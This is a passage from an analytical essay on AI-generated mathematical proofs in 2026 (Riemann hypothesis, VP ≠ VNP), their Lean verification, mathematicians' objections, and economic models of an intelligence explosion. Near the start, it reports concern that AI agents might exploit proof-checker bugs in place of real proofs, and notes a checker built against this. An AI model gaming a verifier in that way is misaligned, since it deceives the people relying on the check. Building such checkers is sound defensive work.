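3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs by different people in different programming languages.

The fourth check guards against a flaw in Lean itself. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner says he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, and con-leche accepted the Riemann proof.

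Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of such checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He used Claude Code to run them, but the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whether a person or an AI starts them, and other people got the same results.

### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two ways to turn a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, both formulas add or subtract about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes roughly n^3 steps for an n × n table, or 8,000 steps here. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has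 no comparable shortcut, so that no fixed power of n steps is enough.

Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

n^(c × (ln n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant. The exponent rises very slowly but without limit, so the cost eventually passes n^3, n^100 and every other fixed power. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the true cost may be far higher than either bound.

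In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in logic. He mentions no mathematician who guided either proof the way Alpöge guided Claude. Both proofs come with Lean versions. The result does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, but it raised Aaronson's confidence from 95% to 96% that they differ.

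A day later OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication, completing its October result. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

### How fast mathematics is moving

In August 2026, Claude improved an old bound on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was a by-product of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." A proof came about three months later. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Some had probably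 not updated their forecasts for a while, but an error of about nine years is still very large.

Mathematical results are also building on one another within weeks. According to Alpöge's timeline, OpenAI announced a result on October 6, and by November 16, 41 days later, Anthropic had turned its competitor's idea into a proof of a 167-year-old conjecture.

A skeptic could say that AI companies try thousands of problems and publish the ones that turn out to be easy for AI. That fairly describes the October papers, but it doesn't explain the November result. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for decades beforehand people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously capable AI.

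The October count does exaggerate the pace in another way, because OpenAI published in one day what its model had produced over a longer period. The Unique Games paper, for example, is dated September 23. The number of major problems solved per year over several years would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it yet for models this capable.

### How long it takes to understand a proof

The day after the October release, almost no one understood any of the proofs, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. Progress since then has varied widely:

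| Result | Release | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | October 6 | Specialists had worked through the proof by October 19 |
| Matrix multiplication in n^2.25 steps | October 6 | Independent mathematicians rewrote the argument and extended it by late November |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | Four days later, experts could not make sense of Alpöge's outline |
| Faster method for finding the cheapest network that links a set of points | November 23 | Three computer scientists checked and simplified the AI's ideas before publishing |

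Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop." He expects other mathematicians to simplify it enormously, perhaps soon.

If every October result took one team of specialists two weeks, as the quasi-Riemann proof did, one team would need about 14 years for all 372, and fifty teams would need about 15 weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic released several more major proofs within seven weeks, so a backlog can build up. Two weeks may be optimistic, since the quasi-Riemann proof used familiar ideas and attracted the best people in the field. Kahn reports that some mathematicians expect the work to take months or even years. But AI can shorten it. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra to state a central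 part of the Unique Games argument clearly, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

### What the Fields medallists objected to

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned about this before the largest releases. Tao (2026) published their September 11 statement on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

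According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the medallists explained that solved problems used to be a useful proxy for mathematical progress because a person's solution to a famous problem usually contained a new idea or method. Other mathematicians discussed and simplified it until students could learn it, which sometimes took decades. If companies use the number of solved problems as a benchmark, they can raise it without producing ideas anyone can use. The medallists also complained that companies had rushed out some solutions without proper citations, and they worried about how students will learn to do research.

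Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He cited the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The comparison only partly supports his case, because people wrote that proof and each part had an author who could explain it.

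The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. By that definition, Alpöge's 17 million lines are not yet a proof. Their objection concerns the purpose of proofs and does not challenge the Lean result, since the hypothesis is true even if no one can explain why.

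The medallists' argument partly supports Clark's claim and partly weakens it. Their complaint that people need time to digest results supports his observation that people are struggling to keep up. But if progress in mathematics means understanding, AI has greatly sped up one part of the work, and people's ability to absorb the results now limits progress. Mathematics as a whole may therefore have accelerated much less than the list of solved problems suggests.

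### Fields with and without automatic checking

One of Sutherland's independent checkers checked the entire Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. That speed affects how people judge the result, and it also lets a model make thousands of attempts without a person judging each one, as in the rewriting of chip circuits. OpenAI's model could fail on some 3,600 problems without taking up anyone's time in a laboratory.

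Experimental sciences have no such checker. A biologist who wants to know what an enzyme does has to make and test it, which can take months, and an ambiguous result may mean that either the idea or the experiment was wrong. In physics, the obstacle is often a lack of data. In November, a Stanford physicist posted a theory of quantum gravity after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A computer could check the theory's algebra, but only observation could show that gravity behaves as the theory describes.

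The division only roughly follows the boundaries between subjects. Biologists also search databases, which AI can do very quickly, and Anthropic's most publicized biological discovery came from such a search. Mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

CRISPR is a defense system in bacteria that recognizes and cuts the DNA of viruses, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The agents worked roughly 20,000 hours in total, about as many as a full-time employee works in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

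Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

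Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen data could not have reached the agents by either route. The reply does not rule out Mestre's own explanation, because staff could have steered the agents toward a promising kind of enzyme without having seen his work. Complete records of the instructions people gave the agents would help settle the matter.

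Even on Anthropic's account, this is weak evidence that biology is moving too fast for people to follow. If the two findings are the same, a human team had already made the discovery. The agents may have reached it much faster, and two independent searches with the same result would be a good sign that the system is real. But determining its function still requires laboratory experiments, and adding more agents would not make bacteria grow faster.

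### Is Clark's definition met?

In mathematics, a singularity has arguably begun. Since October, AI has produced important results faster than specialists can understand them, and the strongest examples came after Clark's lecture. People can still keep up in the narrower sense of knowing what is true, since a check in Lean confirmed the Riemann hypothesis within a day. The results also cover only a short period, and specialists may catch up if AI becomes as good at explaining proofs as it is at finding them. But Clark was speaking about science and technology in general, and neither the enzyme search nor his own examples establish that a singularity has begun there.

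The proofs are less relevant to the other senses of "singularity." The failed Metaculus forecasts fit Vinge's idea of an unpredictable future only loosely, because he expected unpredictability to come from minds greater than human ones, while these forecasters misjudged a project that a human mathematician was guiding. The proofs have no bearing on Kurzweil's merger of people with machines.

An intelligence explosion would require AI to use such discoveries to build better AI. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues that this is starting to happen and notes that AI models run on matrix multiplication. The new theorem is a poor example of this because it describes how the amount of computation grows for enormous matrices, and the methods with the lowest exponents have long been too cumbersome for matrices of practical size. OpenAI's November proof also rules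 out any method with an exponent below 9/4.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger because it concerns the training methods and doesn't depend on whether the theorems are useful. He expects the methods that worked on the Riemann hypothesis to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," including some of the work of improving AI. It is easy to test whether a training program runs faster, but much harder to test whether a research direction is worth a year of a company's computing power. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence that AI will become good at the first kind of work than at the second.

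## Could faster chip design and research add up to an intelligence explosion?

Faster chip design and research could add up to an intelligence explosion if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Nobody knows yet whether it would. Published estimates of the return on research effort fall on both sides of the threshold for this acceleration, and several leave out the computing power that experiments need. The chip gains announced so far are one-time improvements, each equal to at most a few months of ordinary progress.

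### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation depends on how much of the total time that part takes. The same rule applies to a research team. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made 80% of the work on a 100-day project eight times as fast, that part would take 10 days instead of 80. The other 20 days of work would be unchanged, so the project would take 30 days and go about 3.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than 5 times as fast.

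That ceiling holds only while the share p stays the same. If AI took over 95% of the work instead of 80%, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 20. Something like this is happening at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. But its staff have more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so the bottleneck has partly moved from writing code to choosing what to do.

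The economist Jones (2025) generalizes the point to any field of research. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. A very capable AI system may therefore speed up software design a great deal and cancer research much less.

Amdahl's law gives the speed of a process at one moment. An intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising, which depends on whether improvements in AI produce enough further improvements.

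### When each improvement pays for the next

Economists usually study this question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI that does all its own research on a fixed stock of chips, the model works as follows:

1. Research effort accumulates. A hundred people working for two years put in as much effort as 200 people working for one.
2. Each doubling of cumulative effort yields r doublings of efficiency, which is the amount of useful work AI does with the same computing power.
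3. One doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before it.
4. Doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run.
5. Twice as many researchers have to supply 2^(1/r) times as much effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
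|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that, in practice, r would fall below 1 as AI approached physical limits. They expect any acceleration to be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

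The formula also assumes that researchers working at the same time never duplicate one another's work. Duplication slows the change in doubling times, whether they are getting shorter or longer, but for a given r it does not change the threshold.

A value of r below 1 would rule out an explosion in this model, but not dramatic progress. Suppose efficiency now doubles every nine months, and automation at first makes research ten times as fast. With r = 0.8, each doubling would then take longer than the last, but 13 doublings, an improvement of more than 8,000 times, would still take only about three and a half years, compared with nearly ten at the old pace. These figures assume that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows research.

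*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that, by past estimates, progress in algorithms does not accelerate on its own when the number of researchers is fixed. Acceleration would require another feedback loop, such as AI that adds to the research workforce. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors wrote that an acceleration might fade for lack of data, computing power or experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

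### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers record how much stronger each change makes it and how many tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate r at 0.83, slightly below the threshold.

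Evidence from other kinds of software is thinner. For example, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years for computer vision, and it used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for effort. Its median estimates for the four fields it studied this way were all above 1, but none of the differences from 1 was statistically significant.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this kind of evidence in 2025 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They considered a range of 0.5 to 2 reasonable, after allowing for limits on computing power for experiments. Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models and computer vision. In October 2026, Tadepalli added a new estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compared it with earlier ones.

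| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole US economy | 0.32 | Not given | Bloom and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| AI software | None | 0.5–2 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden, cited by Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
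| Computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most estimates for AI software are centered slightly above 1, but only the estimate for language models has a range that excludes 1. That estimate could also be too high or too low because it uses published papers to measure effort, while language models borrow ideas from other fields and companies do not publish all their research.

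Tadepalli's estimate of r depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies becomes about 2.4 times as large. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. But the efficiency growth rates from his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17. With the lowest, r would be about 0.1.

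He also objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable. In the usual model, enough first-year students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For an intelligence explosion, Tadepalli instead requires two things to improve quickly enough: AI's efficiency on tasks it can already do, and the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If only the share improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

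To estimate the second, he used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He estimated that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the range is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore more likely to be the obstacle.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence and the data are poor. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look more likely, and AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions, which makes an explosion look less likely.

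### Are the easy ideas running out?

Some improvements can be made only once. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The next improvement as large as these will probably take more work.

This is a strong objection to the idea that smarter machines must lead to an explosion, but r already takes it into account. Any finite r means that ideas are getting harder to find, and an explosion depends on whether a growing AI workforce can outpace that difficulty. For the US economy as a whole, the estimate of 0.32 implies that each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. The estimates for software are much higher, which is the main reason to expect AI research to behave differently.

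Past returns may not last, which weakens this reply. Researchers estimated r over periods in which research effort doubled a few times, and an explosion would require many more doublings. AI systems doing research would also have to get the same returns as the human researchers whose work produced the historical data.

### Do experiments need too much computing power?

If a company had a million AI researchers and no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let people try more complex ideas.

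How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. To investigate, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between research labor and computing power from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means the two can readily replace each other, while zero means extra researchers are useless without extra computing power.

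Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second used the number of experiments a company could run on AI models close in size to the largest of the day. These experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, because the largest AI models grew so fast. The second model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two models produced opposite results from the same 27 observations, so the data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that all four companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a figure they based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

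If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion from software alone becomes implausible, because the fixed supply of computing power eventually limits research. If it is exactly 1, the threshold for r rises. It is 2 when labor and computing power count equally, as in the square-root model that Cotra used to estimate how much AI speeds up research. None of the central estimates in the table is that high, although some already allow for limited computing power.

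Defenders of the intelligence explosion idea argue that a limit may be too high to matter for a long time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a common economic formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. The elasticity measures how easily labor can substitute for computing power. By that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take 12 days. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With labor and computing power weighted equally, it is 32 times for an elasticity of 0.83 and 2 times for an elasticity of 0.5.

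Another reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. This works only if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in 2025 that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. This finding favors the skeptics, although AI researchers might get better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

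### Factories and power plants

If software alone can't sustain an explosion, better and more plentiful chips might. Davidson and colleagues describe feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production, and guess at the chance that progress would accelerate once AI had automated the relevant work:

| What AI improves | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
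| Software and chip technology | About 4 for chip technology | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Above 1 for chip production | About 90% |

The chances rise because the loops reinforce one another. For example, better chip technology lets a company run more AI researchers and train more capable models. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and their percentages exclude deliberate limits such as regulation. Chip production would also require robots that can build and run factories.

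The value of r for chips does not account for the time it takes to make them. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Adding power supply can take as long. The typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Anthropic lists chip manufacture and power grid expansion among the things that could hold back AI progress.

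A fixed delay can turn an explosion into ordinary exponential growth. Suppose each doubling in Solomonoff's speed explosion (2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on) also required one year of construction that AI can't shorten. The doublings would then take 3 years, 2 years, 18 months, 15 months and so on, but never less than a year. The total time would grow without limit, so speed would never become infinite. To avoid this, designers would have to make each generation a bigger jump than the last, or AI would have to shorten construction too.

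*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that research may need physical labor and equipment, and that a few years could pass before more AI research leads to new technology. Such delays weaken the case for a sudden explosion more than the case for a decade of fast progress. Existing factories can produce better chip designs, and software improvements don't need a factory.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several feedback loops, including one in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. The paper also found that bottlenecks did not change this result if AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough. The result depends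 on these assumptions, and full automation of software research is a very large one.

### Does adoption set the pace?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly its abilities improve. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products, and they say the last two steps limit the pace because people and institutions change slowly.

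Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which also required new ways of organizing and training workers. This took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argue that developers need experience from real use to make products reliable, so slow adoption holds back later versions.

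Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it used to do only occasionally, but that software work will still face largely the same constraints.

The argument is persuasive about the economy, where AI's effects on productivity are still hard to see. It is less persuasive about AI companies, which adopt their own tools within days and can test much of the resulting code automatically. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while hospitals and factories changed little. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and that bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people.

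If customers adopt AI too slowly, though, investors may stop financing the computing power that the laboratories' research depends on.

### What a 14% gain in a chip is worth

OpenAI's result with AMD, a gain of up to 14% in parts of a graphics processor, is easier to judge beside the normal rate of improvement. The computing power that a dollar buys has been rising by roughly 40% a year for the graphics processors used in AI. At that rate, the time needed for a 14% gain is

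ln(1.14) / ln(1.40) = 0.39 years

or about five months. This is generous, because the 14% applies only to the best of the improved blocks and is not a gain in performance per dollar. If the whole chip shrank by only 2.8%, as in the earlier example, and cost were proportional to area, the gain would be worth about one month.

A single gain moves the whole curve up once and leaves its slope unchanged. A lasting rise in the rate of improvement starts smaller but soon overtakes it:

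| Years from now | 40% a year | A single 14% gain, then 40% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 57.7 |

After ten years, the chip with the single gain is still 14% ahead of the original trend, while the one that improves by 50% a year is twice as good as that trend.

AI might find another 14% improvement in every generation of chips. If a generation lasted two years, the yearly growth rate would rise from 40% to about 49%. That would matter to the industry, but growth would still be exponential. An explosion would require better chips to cause ever larger gains or ever shorter generations. Even repeating the first gain may be difficult, because circuits that AI has already optimized leave less to improve.

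Chip gains also take a long time to feed back into research. AI work on Jalapeño began nearly two years before the chip's planned use in data centers, whereas researchers can start using an improved training program the day it is finished. Chip design is therefore more likely to raise the limit on computing power over several years than to drive a rapid feedback loop by itself.

### Evidence that would favor each side

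The two sides expect different things from the next few years:

| What to measure | Would favor an explosion | Would favor a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gained per doubling of research effort | More than one doubling, several times in a row | Less than one doubling, or a falling return |
| Progress by teams with a fixed supply of computing power | It keeps speeding up as AI researchers improve | It levels off while experiments wait for chips |
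| Tests on small models | They reliably predict what works on the largest ones | Most useful ideas need tests close to full size |
| Successive generations of chips | Larger gains at shorter intervals, measured on finished chips | Similar or smaller gains, at intervals set by manufacturing |
| Income from AI customers | It pays for rapidly growing computing power | It falls short, and investment slows |

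Tadepalli thinks the efficiency of leading models is the most valuable thing to measure. In his simulations, knowing its rate of improvement exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

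AI companies could also test the computing limit directly by giving some research teams, chosen at random, twice as much computing power as others and comparing what they discover. If the extra computing power made little difference, the case for a bottleneck would be much weaker. The trial would be expensive, and a result from human teams might not apply to AI researchers.

METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This is a single change of pace, so it is compatible with both sides. It would take several more doublings of efficiency to tell which side is right. In the simple model, the fifth doubling takes 37% less time than the first if r is 1.2, and twice as long if r is 0.8.
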